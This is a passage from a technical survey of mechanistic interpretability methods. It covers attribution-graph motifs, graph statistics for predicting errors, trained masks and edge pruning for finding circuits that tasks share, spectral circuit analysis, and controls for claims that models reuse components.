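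The signs of the edges also matter, but a triad census ignores them. In another of Kenney's loops, a layer 14 feature for the general idea of a capital promotes a similar feature in layer 16 through a feature in layer 15, but its direct edge to the layer 16 feature is negative. The two routes partly cancel, whereas in most of the strongest loops they reinforce each other. The census counts both kinds of loop as the same pattern. Each of the three edges can be positive or negative, so the loop has eight versions, and an analyst who wants to draw conclusions about function should count them separately.

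Motif counts can still help find candidates for reuse if the analyst tracks which nodes take part. *Node-Specific Triad Pattern Mining for Complex-Network Analysis* (2014) computes Z-scores for the patterns around each node instead of for the whole network. Applying this to attribution graphs could reveal features that sit in the middle of unusually many loops in several tasks. The analyst would then ablate such a feature in each task and check whether the node at the end of the loop loses the input that the indirect route supplies.

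### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Researchers have also used graph-level statistics to predict whether a model's answer is right. This tests whether a graph's shape carries information about the computation, without requiring any claim about individual components.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compared attribution graphs for right and wrong answers that models gave using retrieved documents. They built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers by LLaMA-3 8B Instruct on each of three benchmarks, combining features at the same token into one node. Graphs for right answers had longer paths, more edges, and fewer sets of three nodes with no edges between them. PageRank, which scores nodes by how much flow reaches them, was also spread more evenly across the nodes in these graphs. Graphs from Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences.

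These measures overlap a good deal. For graphs of the same size, average degree is density multiplied by a constant, and the share of unconnected triads falls automatically as density rises. If 10% of pairs are connected at random, about 73% of triads have no edges. At 15%, the share is about 61%. Without a null model matched for density, the triad counts may add nothing to the finding that right answers have denser graphs. Guo and colleagues also define a "branch" as two nodes that feed a third, but then interpret a high number of branches as one node passing information to several others, so the meaning of this measure is unclear. All three benchmarks use questions that combine several passages, so agreement among them can't show whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

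In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step, built an attribution graph for each step with per-layer transcoders, and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from statistics of the pruned graph. The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, where chance is 50.

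| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

A classifier trained on graph statistics detects errors within a domain better than the best of the other methods, which use output probabilities or hidden states. Most of this advantage disappears when the classifier is trained on one domain and tested on another. It transfers somewhat between Boolean and arithmetic expressions, which both consist of operators and nested brackets, but does slightly worse than chance between Boolean expressions and GSM8K word problems, in both directions. A classifier trained on all three domains works well on arithmetic and GSM8K, but it may have learned a separate error signature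 for each domain.

The wiring itself contributes little. When Zhao and colleagues removed the topological statistics, such as density and centrality, the arithmetic score fell from 92.5 to 90.9. Removing the statistics on individual nodes' activation and influence lowered it to 88.3, and removing the global statistics lowered it to 89.6. The global statistics include the probability and entropy of the model's output, which an analyst can read without building a graph.

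Individual features were more useful than motif counts for correcting errors. Given the expression $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$, the model correctly added $5+9$ but then multiplied the result, 14, by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the flag to an unusually active feature in the last layer that is associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying an underactive feature. Two examples are too few to tell how often such corrections work, but both required knowing what a particular feature does, and a motif count doesn't include that information.

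## Learning which parts tasks share with masks and gradients

Attribution methods score each unit separately, so they can miss units that substitute for one another. If either of two heads can supply the answer, activation patching gives both a low score. Researchers can instead search for the whole set at once by training a mask that switches parts of the model on and off.

### Training a mask

A mask $m$ has one value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each weight, edge or component. The model's own weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and training adjusts only the mask to minimise

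$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(x;\theta\odot m),\,y\big)\right] + \lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the error on the task when each weight is multiplied by its mask value. The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the sparsity weight, for every weight kept. In the best mask, a weight stays only if removing it would raise the error by more than $\lambda$.

The finished mask should contain only zeros and ones. A weight multiplied by 0.3 is still present but has a different effect, so a network with fractional mask values may compute something that the original doesn't. But gradient descent can't train a value that jumps between 0 and 1, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump.

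Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, get round this by making each choice random. Every weight has a trainable logit $l_i$, from which they draw a sample

$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. The mask value is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the mask keeps the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, which is 88% for a logit of 2. This method is called Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. The forward pass uses this rounded value, while the backward pass uses the gradient of $s_i$ as if the rounding had not happened, a substitution known as the straight-through estimator. After training, the mask keeps every weight for which $\sigma(l_i)$ is above 0.5.

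The hard-concrete distribution avoids the substitution. It draws a similar sample $s$ between 0 and 1, stretches it and clips the ends:

$$z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2s - 0.1)\big)$$

Samples below about 0.08 become exactly 0, and samples above about 0.92 become exactly 1. Values in between stay fractional and carry a gradient, and a threshold removes any fractional values left at the end.

### Masks for several tasks

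The simplest way to look for sharing is to train one mask per task and intersect the results. An analyst can also train a common mask $c$ together with a specific mask $m_t$ for each of $T$ tasks:

$$\min_{c,\,m_1,\dots,m_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\big(1-(1-c)(1-m_t)\big) + \lambda_c\sum_i c_i + \lambda_s\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i m_{t,i}$$

$L_t$ is the error on task $t$, and its argument is a mask that keeps every unit in either $c$ or $m_t$. If $k$ tasks need a unit, keeping it in their specific masks adds $k\lambda_s$ to the penalty, while keeping it in the common mask adds $\lambda_c$. The common mask gives the smaller penalty when $k$ is greater than $\lambda_c/\lambda_s$. With $\lambda_c = 5\lambda_s$, a unit has to be useful for at least six tasks to be placed in the common mask. The analyst chooses this ratio in advance, and so decides what counts as shared.

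Separate and joint masks can give different results when heads are redundant. Suppose either of two heads could do the copying in two tasks. Separate masks may keep one head for the first task and the other for the second, which looks like no sharing. If $\lambda_c$ is less than $2\lambda_s$, the joint objective keeps the same head for both tasks, which looks like complete sharing. The full model may use both heads in both tasks, so separate masks can understate reuse, and a joint mask shows only that the tasks could share a unit.

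The strength of the sparsity penalty can also change the measured overlap. Suppose two tasks each need 100 weights and have 50 of them in common, a Jaccard index of 0.33. If a weak penalty lets both masks keep the same 200 unnecessary weights as well, the index rises to 0.71. Csordás and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can make modules seem to share more than they do, and that a strong one can discard weights the task needs. They train a mask on the full task, increase the penalty until performance starts to drop, then reduce it until performance is adequate, for example above 95% of the original. They also found more sharing in networks that were too small for their task. An analyst should report the overlap at several penalties and the accuracy at each.

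### The same function learned twice

Csordás and colleagues used masks to check whether ordinary networks reuse one module when they perform the same function twice. In their main test, a network received four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units. A network that reused its parts would send both pairs through the same adder. In a second test, the network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations.

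They trained a mask for each operation, then inverted it to remove the weights it had kept. The table shows accuracy after they removed the weights for the first operation in each test.

| Test | Network | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions, separate inputs and outputs | Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| Two additions, separate inputs and outputs | LSTM (recurrent) | 2% | 100% |
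| Addition and multiplication, shared inputs and outputs | Feedforward | 13% | 69% |
| Addition and multiplication, shared inputs and outputs | LSTM (recurrent) | 2% | 6% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. Addition and multiplication were harder to separate, although they are different functions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are. They suspect that routing different inputs to one module is hard for a network because the weights that route information also transform it.

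To check that their masks could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, which made the two indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. The masks were also stable. In an image classifier, two masks trained separately for the same pair of classes had an average Jaccard index of 0.93.

The two additions may still be less separate than their low overlap suggests. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask in the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact, the network got about 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They infer that the network contains several subnetworks that can each add. A mask keeps one of these and discards the rest, as ACDC does with redundant edges.

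They also studied a small transformer on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained it on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on a subset that left out certain combinations. The masked network did much worse on the missing combinations, even though the same rules apply to them. This suggests the transformer had weights specific to particular combinations of words.

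Later results on pretrained transformers are more mixed. The high overlap that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium is compatible with the earlier result, because all prompts to a language model pass through the same embeddings and unembedding. Mondorf and colleagues' string operations also had the same inputs and outputs, but few of the circuits for one operation could perform another.

### Subnetworks for subroutines

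*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) asked whether a network that learns a compound rule has separate parts for the rule's two halves. In one task, the network sees four images, each with two shapes. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this rule.

After training a network to near-perfect accuracy, the researchers trained a mask to select a subnetwork that judges whether one shape is inside the other and ignores contact. They tested this subnetwork on images that break only the "inside" condition and images that break only the "contact" condition. They then removed the subnetwork from the full model and repeated the tests. If the network has a separate module for each condition, the subnetwork should do better on "inside", and the model without it should do better on "contact". If the network has learned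 only the combination, neither should do better on one condition than on the other.

Lepori and colleagues ran this test on three image architectures and on a small BERT language model, using rules about grammatical agreement for the language model. They trained three models per image task and ran the mask search three times for each model and condition. Many models showed the modular pattern, though most didn't separate the conditions perfectly. Language models pretrained on text showed the pattern more consistently than those trained from scratch.

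Removing the subnetwork from the full model is a stronger test than running the subnetwork alone. The full model always treats an image without contact as breaking the rule, but the mask has to make the network accept such images, and the optimiser might achieve this by deleting whatever detects contact. If removing the subnetwork lowers performance only on "inside", that shows the full model normally uses those weights for that condition.

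### Pruning edges in transformers

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, brought trained masks to circuit discovery in language models. They give each edge from component $j$ to a later component $i$ a mask value $z_{ji}$. The input to component $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j<i}\Big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\Big)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of $j$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde y_j$ is its output on the corrupted one. The sum includes the token embeddings. At $z_{ji}=0$, the edge carries only the corrupted signal, exactly as in activation patching. Because each component may receive a different mixture, the program can't add outputs into a single residual stream and has to store them separately, which takes more memory.

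The loss is the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, plus a term that pushes the mask towards a target sparsity. The researchers had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node, which can remove all its outgoing edges at once. They also trained and tested on different examples, whereas earlier studies had often evaluated circuits on the examples used to find them.

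On indirect object identification with 30 templates, the method found circuits in GPT-2 Small that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs.

The test most relevant to reuse was on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues had the model evaluate Boolean expressions, either from an instruction or from solved examples in the prompt, and trained a mask for each format. Each resulting circuit kept under 0.04% of the edges (at most about 1,550) and matched the full model's performance. Of the edges in the smaller circuit, 62.7% were also in the larger one. Two random sets of this size would share fewer than one edge on average. Each circuit also worked well on the other format, and the shared edges alone performed well above chance.

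Overlap and transfer agree here, which makes the result stronger than either would alone. But both formats pose the same problem, so this is evidence of reuse across prompts rather than across tasks. Without circuits from repeated samples of one format, we also can't tell whether the remaining 37% reflects a difference between formats or noise in the search.

### Whether masks find subnetworks or create them

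The main objection to trained masks is that an optimiser can find a subnetwork that performs a task even though the full model does the task differently or can't do it at all. Csordás and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Zhou and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights. Some of the resulting subnetworks performed far better than chance. Because the weights were untrained, this ability came from the selection of which ones to delete.

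Deletion can do this in a trained model too. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and another subtracts 2. These effects cancel in the full model, but with a mask that removes the second head, the model gives the right answer. Training the mask to match the full model's outputs, as edge pruning does, penalises this solution.

However, a mask can match the model's outputs and still keep parts the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model has a backup head that copies the answer only when the main copying head fails. A mask that removes the main head and keeps the backup would reproduce the model's output through the backup. Removing only the backup head from the full model can help detect this, because performance would not change. But performance may also stay the same after removing a head that does contribute, because another route can make up for the loss.

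Csordás and colleagues used two further safeguards against masks that create a new method instead of revealing the network's existing one. They trained masks only on subsets of the original training data, so the network didn't need any new ability. They also masked only the early or only the late layers and left the rest unmasked. If masking had created a new method, the masked layers would probably have sent signals that the unmasked layers couldn't use. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on double addition with its early layers masked, perhaps because the mask cut off some of several parallel routes partway through. A smaller version of the network didn't have this problem.

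Training the same kind of mask on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much the optimiser can achieve just by deleting parts. A stricter test is to ablate the parts outside the circuit adversarially, in whichever way does the most damage, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does. Training models to have sparse weights may also leave fewer alternative circuits for the optimiser to find.

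### Shared directions in gradients

*Beyond Patching* introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which finds circuits without training a mask. It needs several paraphrases of each prompt but no corrupted prompts. The idea is that gradients for paraphrases should agree where they reflect the task and differ where they reflect the wording.

For each of 100 prompts, SCA computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights on five paraphrases and takes the average. It then divides the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer. Within each block, singular value decomposition finds the directions in weight space that account for most of the 100 averaged gradients. SCA keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the gradients' squared length. The score of a unit $u$, which is either a head or one of the two MLP weight matrices, is

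$$I(u) = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\bar g_i}{\lVert \bar g_i\rVert}\right\rVert \times \frac{\lVert U_u\rVert_F^2}{d_u}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $\bar g_i$ is the averaged gradient for prompt $i$ in the unit's block, $U_u$ is the part of the retained directions that belongs to $u$, and $d_u$ is the unit's number of weights. The first factor is 1 if all prompts pull the block in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. The second measures how much of the shared directions runs through the unit, relative to its size.

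To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the top heads with their activations from corrupted prompts and measured how quickly performance fell. In GPT-2 Small, SCA was about as good as EAP and EAP-IG on nine of twelve tasks and somewhat worse on three. This shows that the model depends on the heads SCA ranks highly, but not that those heads could do the task alone.

On indirect object identification, the researchers also compared SCA's ranking with a circuit of 26 heads that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. SCA's top ten heads all belonged to this circuit, as did EAP-IG's. Over the whole ranking, SCA had an average precision of 0.69, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP methods and about 0.18 for a random order. SCA tended to miss the heads that detect repetition. This is a serious weakness when searching for shared components, because these heads were among those that two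 tasks reused in Merullo and colleagues' comparison.

The evidence for consistency is limited. Average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 whether SCA used 2 or 15 paraphrases per prompt, and it was highest with 2, so extra paraphrases seem to add little. Extracting circuits from separate sets of paraphrases, with both SCA and EAP-IG, would test consistency more directly.

SCA can also compare tasks. If two tasks have retained directions $U_u^s$ and $U_u^t$ in the same unit, their overlap is

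$$\frac{\lVert (U_u^s)^\top U_u^t\rVert_F^2}{\min(\rho_s,\rho_t)}$$

where $\rho_s$ and $\rho_t$ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies inside the other's span. This asks more than whether both tasks use a head, since they could depend on different directions in its weights. But the random directions that serve as a null model are easy to beat. A head in GPT-2 Small has 98,304 weights in this analysis, so two random sets of up to 100 directions have an expected overlap of about 0.001 or less. Any general tendency of gradients to point the same way would exceed that.

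The researchers therefore added a causal test. They restricted the residual stream to directions associated with a set of units and measured the change in the logit difference. Nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 Small, which SCA labels universal, improved all twelve tasks. Two units specialised for subject–verb agreement improved the three agreement tasks by 0.53–0.80 and two tasks about choosing "he" or "she" by 2.20 and 0.95. The model may use the same parts to match a verb to its subject and a pronoun to the person it refers to. Logit differences vary in scale between tasks, so the larger numbers don't mean that the units matter more for pronouns.

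The universal heads did not replicate well. In Pythia-160M, SCA placed them mainly in layers 9 and 10, and they had little effect on most tasks. Their largest improvements were on the two pronoun tasks, where a random set of 22 units did better. The labels also depend on the threshold for universal units. In GPT-2 Small, lowering it by 20% changed the labels of 36 of the 168 units.

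## Controls for a claim of reuse

Each search method produces a candidate set of heads, neurons or features that several tasks appear to share. It can produce such a set even when the model reuses nothing. The table lists the controls in the recommended order. The first two need only a few hundred prompts per task and rule out many claims, while the last two may require new dictionaries.

| Control | Failure it detects |
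|---|---|
| Ablate matched random sets | Any damage of this size would harm the tasks |
| Ablate the set on tasks predicted not to use it | The set is general infrastructure |
| Test on new prompts and new tasks | The set fits only the prompts used to find it |
| Repeat the search with a second attribution method | The set reflects the bias of one method |
| Repeat the ablation with a second baseline | The replacement value causes the damage |
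| Retrain the dictionary (for features only) | The shared feature exists in only one dictionary |
| Repeat the search on a randomly initialised model | The overlap exists without any learning |

Before ablating a set of components, the analyst should write down what the set is supposed to do and which tasks should need it. If a set of heads copies tokens from the prompt, ablating it should harm performance on tasks whose answer is in the prompt, such as indirect object identification, but do little harm to two-digit addition. Without a written prediction, it is easy to conclude that every task harmed by the ablation uses the set.

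### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst finds the same eight attention heads in the circuits for tasks A and B, claims that both tasks use them for copying, and predicts that tasks C and D don't use them. The model's normal accuracy is 90% on all four tasks. The analyst ablates the eight heads, then many random sets of eight other heads from the same layers. The table shows the average drop in accuracy from ablating the random sets and two possible results for the shared heads.

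| Points of accuracy lost (invented) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared heads, general infrastructure | 40 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Shared heads, selective sharing | 40 | 40 | 12 | 9 |

In both cases the heads are necessary for A and B, because both tasks lose 30 points more when these heads are ablated than when random heads are. If C and D lose 38 points, the prediction fails. The heads are then useful for tasks in general, and the ablation gives no reason to think that A and B share a copying step. With 200 test prompts per task, each loss has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between 40 and 38 points is within sampling error.

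If ablating the set of heads lowers accuracy on tasks C and D by only 12 and 9 points, about as much as ablating random heads does, the result supports selective sharing. The analyst should still check that ablation can lower accuracy on C and D, for example by ablating each task's own circuit. If the model is already near chance on a task, its accuracy can barely fall, so the task would appear not to use any set of heads.

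The random sets of heads have to be run on C and D as well as on A and B. If they lower scores on C and D by 36 points, a 38-point drop from the heads being tested would show only that these tasks are fragile, and the claim about A and B could still be right.

Real component circuits often look like the infrastructure case. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG results, ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

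A matched random set may not exist. If the shared set contains 20 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, only six are left for the control. The analyst then has to test a smaller part of the shared set or switch from blocks to neurons.

It is easier to predict which tasks use a component when the tasks have a known structure. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. Others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In a model with sparse weights, they ablated the components that belonged to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy fell on the combined task and mostly held on the single rules, so ablation can damage one task selectively.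 To test reuse, one would ablate the components that "p and q" shares with "(p and q) or r", and check that both tasks fail while a task without "and" doesn't.

### New prompts and a second method

An explanation can fit the text it was based on and fail on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often this happens for single weights in MLP layers. They ablated a weight, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. A rule passed if restoring the weight where it applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight elsewhere undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

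In Pythia-70m, 12.0% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed on the original text, 5.0% had one that passed on new text, and only 0.4% had one that passed reliably across ten further samples. An analyst could test a description of a shared head in the same way, by restoring the head only where the description predicts it acts.

New prompts should also differ in wording. *Certified Circuits* notes that EAP-IG circuits change markedly when the prompts that define a behaviour are paraphrased. New tasks are a harder test. If the heads copy tokens, they should matter for a copying task that wasn't used to find them.

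The second attribution method should differ in kind from the first. EAP-IG and RelP often select different circuits, but both estimate effects from backward passes instead of measuring them, so both can miss the same components. Actual activation patching or a trained mask is a more independent check.

The rule for breaking ties can also affect how much two circuits appear to overlap. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten attention heads in circuits from a dense model and a sparse one. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they chose at random among heads with equal scores. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head first, can select the same heads in two circuits without any evidence that those heads matter.

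The result of running a circuit on its own also depends on which edges the analyst keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A transfer test that keeps the extra edges could make almost any two tasks seem to share a circuit.

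### A second ablation baseline

The value that replaces a unit's activation during ablation can itself cause damage. Suppose an MLP block always adds 5 along some direction of the residual stream, plus a signal between −1 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Zero-ablation removes both the constant and the signal, while mean-ablation replaces the block's output with its average and so removes only the signal. If every task loses 40 points under zero-ablation but only 3 under mean-ablation, the tasks depend on the constant and make little use of the signal.

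Something like this may happen in practice. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of work on sparse models, found nodes whose ablation did a lot of damage but whose activity had no evident meaning. The author suspects that these nodes keep later activations in their normal range, much as a constant would.

Mean-ablation, which replaces a feature's activation with its average, can miss a feature that a task depends on if the average is taken over that task's prompts. For example, a feature for "the answer is a capital city" may be equally active on every prompt in a capitals task, so replacing its activation with the average changes nothing. The average should therefore come from general text and be the same for every task in the comparison.

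According to Makou and colleagues, Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that measures of a circuit's faithfulness are sensitive to how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, and that a good average can hide failures on individual prompts. In the same year, Shi and colleagues ran hypothesis tests on published circuits, and many failed strict tests of whether the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

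The effects of several ablated units can still cancel out when the baseline is changed, which is one reason to choose ablations adversarially, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

### When other heads compensate

An ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later heads may change their output and make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Makou and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) on this behaviour.

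Self-repair can make a shared head look specific to one task. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer in tasks A and B, but in task B a backup head adds 2.5 when the first head is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by 3 in A but by only 0.5 in B, and the analyst concludes that B doesn't use it. Holding all later heads at their normal values during the ablation prevents the backup head from compensating, so the logit falls by 3 in both tasks.

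The same problem affects the control that ablates the set on tasks predicted not to need it. A small loss in performance on such a task can mean that the model doesn't use the set for that task or that other components compensated for its removal. Before claiming that only some tasks share the set, the analyst should repeat the ablation on these control tasks with later components held fixed.

Redundancy is common among learned features too. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ablated cross-layer transcoder features one at a time and found that most had no effect. On average, only about 185 features per circuit search had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Features therefore need to be ablated in groups.

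An analyst can test every combination of components when the set is small. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Such a test can find pairs of heads that matter only together, but each additional head doubles the number of subsets.

### Retrained dictionaries and untrained models

A feature shared by two tasks may be an artifact of the dictionary. Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same data (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025), so one dictionary might have a single feature active in both tasks while another has a separate feature for each. The analyst should train a second dictionary from a new random initialization, match its features to the old ones, and repeat both the overlap measurement and the ablation.

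Retraining can't expose a bias that every dictionary of the same type has. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model that computes Boolean functions in known steps. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. In a language model, this might turn "Dallas, Texas, Austin" into a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The Texas features would be missing from the graph, along with any evidence that other questions use them. A per-layer transcoder is a useful second check because each of its features writes to only one layer.

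The last control repeats the search on a model with the same architecture but random weights. Similar prompts still produce similar activations in such a model, so a dictionary trained on it can contain features that respond to particular words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores of feature interpretability do not separate trained models from random ones. A clear label for a shared feature is therefore poor evidence that training produced the feature.

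If two tasks have a Jaccard index of 0.50 in the random model and 0.55 in the trained one, most of the overlap comes from the architecture and the wording of the prompts. Comparing the trained model with a random one works for overlap, feature labels and wiring patterns, but not for ablation, because the random model has no accuracy to lose.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

Even if a circuit passes these controls, other circuits might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

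They then tried to explain each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in it. An explanation counted as valid if the gates matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid explanations, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues got the same kind of result working in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that behaved like either algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

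The median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, up to about four gates. This suggests that a model trained on many tasks has fewer alternative explanations, but the networks were tiny, and Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in language models too.

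The overlap between two tasks' circuits may therefore depend on which circuits the search happened to return. If each task had 85 perfect circuits, there would be 7,225 pairs to compare, and some pairs might overlap far more than others. Sheng and Fu cite a method that penalises overlap to find very different circuits for a single task in a language model. An analyst could use such a penalty to find the smallest overlap between two tasks' circuits, reverse it to find the largest, and report both.

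A claim about ablation in the full model is safer. "Removing these heads harms performance on tasks A and B but not C and D" can be true whether or not the heads form the only circuit for either A or B, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position, in which an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour.

Reuse may also differ between models that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. A set of units counted as carrying the answer if copying its activations from another input changed the output accordingly more than 90% of the time. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A claim of reuse should therefore name the trained model it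 applies to.

### Tests with a known answer

An analyst can also test the method on a model whose mechanism is known. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit follows from the program. Bhaskar and colleagues recovered the exact circuits of two such models. InterpBench trains models to contain a given circuit, which should make them more like ordinary networks than Tracr's models are.

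The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit-finding methods on a common set of tests. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score and that other attribution methods are competitive. But nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so for these models a benchmark can only score how well a circuit reproduces or explains the model's behaviour.

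Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a reference for testing dictionaries. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block fire at a time. Most of these neurons have a clear meaning, so a good dictionary should recover them. In one layer, they compared the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream with the closest vector in the dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, although it had exactly the right number of features.

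#### Knowledge edits as a planted change

A knowledge edit changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about one fact. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used such edits to make known changes to Gemma-2-2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They built attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder, and looked for features that had appeared or disappeared.

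Across 500 edits, newly active features made up 94.4% of the graph. Friedman and Song also measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect. Only 14.0% of features had an increase larger than nearly all the changes on these control prompts. Without that comparison, the method would have flagged almost the whole graph.

Friedman and Song tested the flagged features by forcing groups of them active or inactive in the unedited model, using 24 edits. The table compares the top 5% with an equal number of features chosen only for their influence. It gives the change in the logit, measured relative to the average over all tokens.

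| Intervention | Flagged features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the new answer | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Suppress the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Promote the new answer, after filtering with control prompts | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress the old answer, after filtering with control prompts | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Knowing what changed helps find features that promote the new answer, but ranking features by influence works as well or better for suppressing the old one. The transcoder also fits the edited model less well. The replacement score falls by a median of about 0.3 on edited prompts, so some of the planted change is probably hidden in the error nodes.

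Across 25 edits, a feature that promotes French words appeared only in edits about French facts. Another feature, which had no clear meaning, appeared in 12 unrelated edits. It was active at the subject of the prompt, in the layers that the editing method changes, and Friedman and Song think it reflects the editing itself. An analyst who looked only for frequent features would have picked this feature as the shared component.

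#### Planting a shared part

Each of these edits changes one fact, so none of them inserts a component that two tasks share, and neither do the other published tests described here. The closest tests used small networks. Csordás and colleagues made two additions indistinguishable in theirs, and Makou and colleagues trained theirs to use separate components for two rules. Both experiments show that a method can detect a known similarity or difference, but neither used a pretrained language model.

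A direct test could compile a program for two tasks into a transformer. Both tasks would start by finding the repeated name in a list. One would then output that name, and the other would output a name that occurs only once. The analyst would know that the tasks share only the first step, and could count how often each method finds it. However, a compiled model is much tidier than a trained one, so passing this test would be only a minimum requirement.

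### Training models with sparse weights

Many of these controls are needed because almost every part of a transformer can influence every later part. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to remove most of those connections during training. They trained models on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

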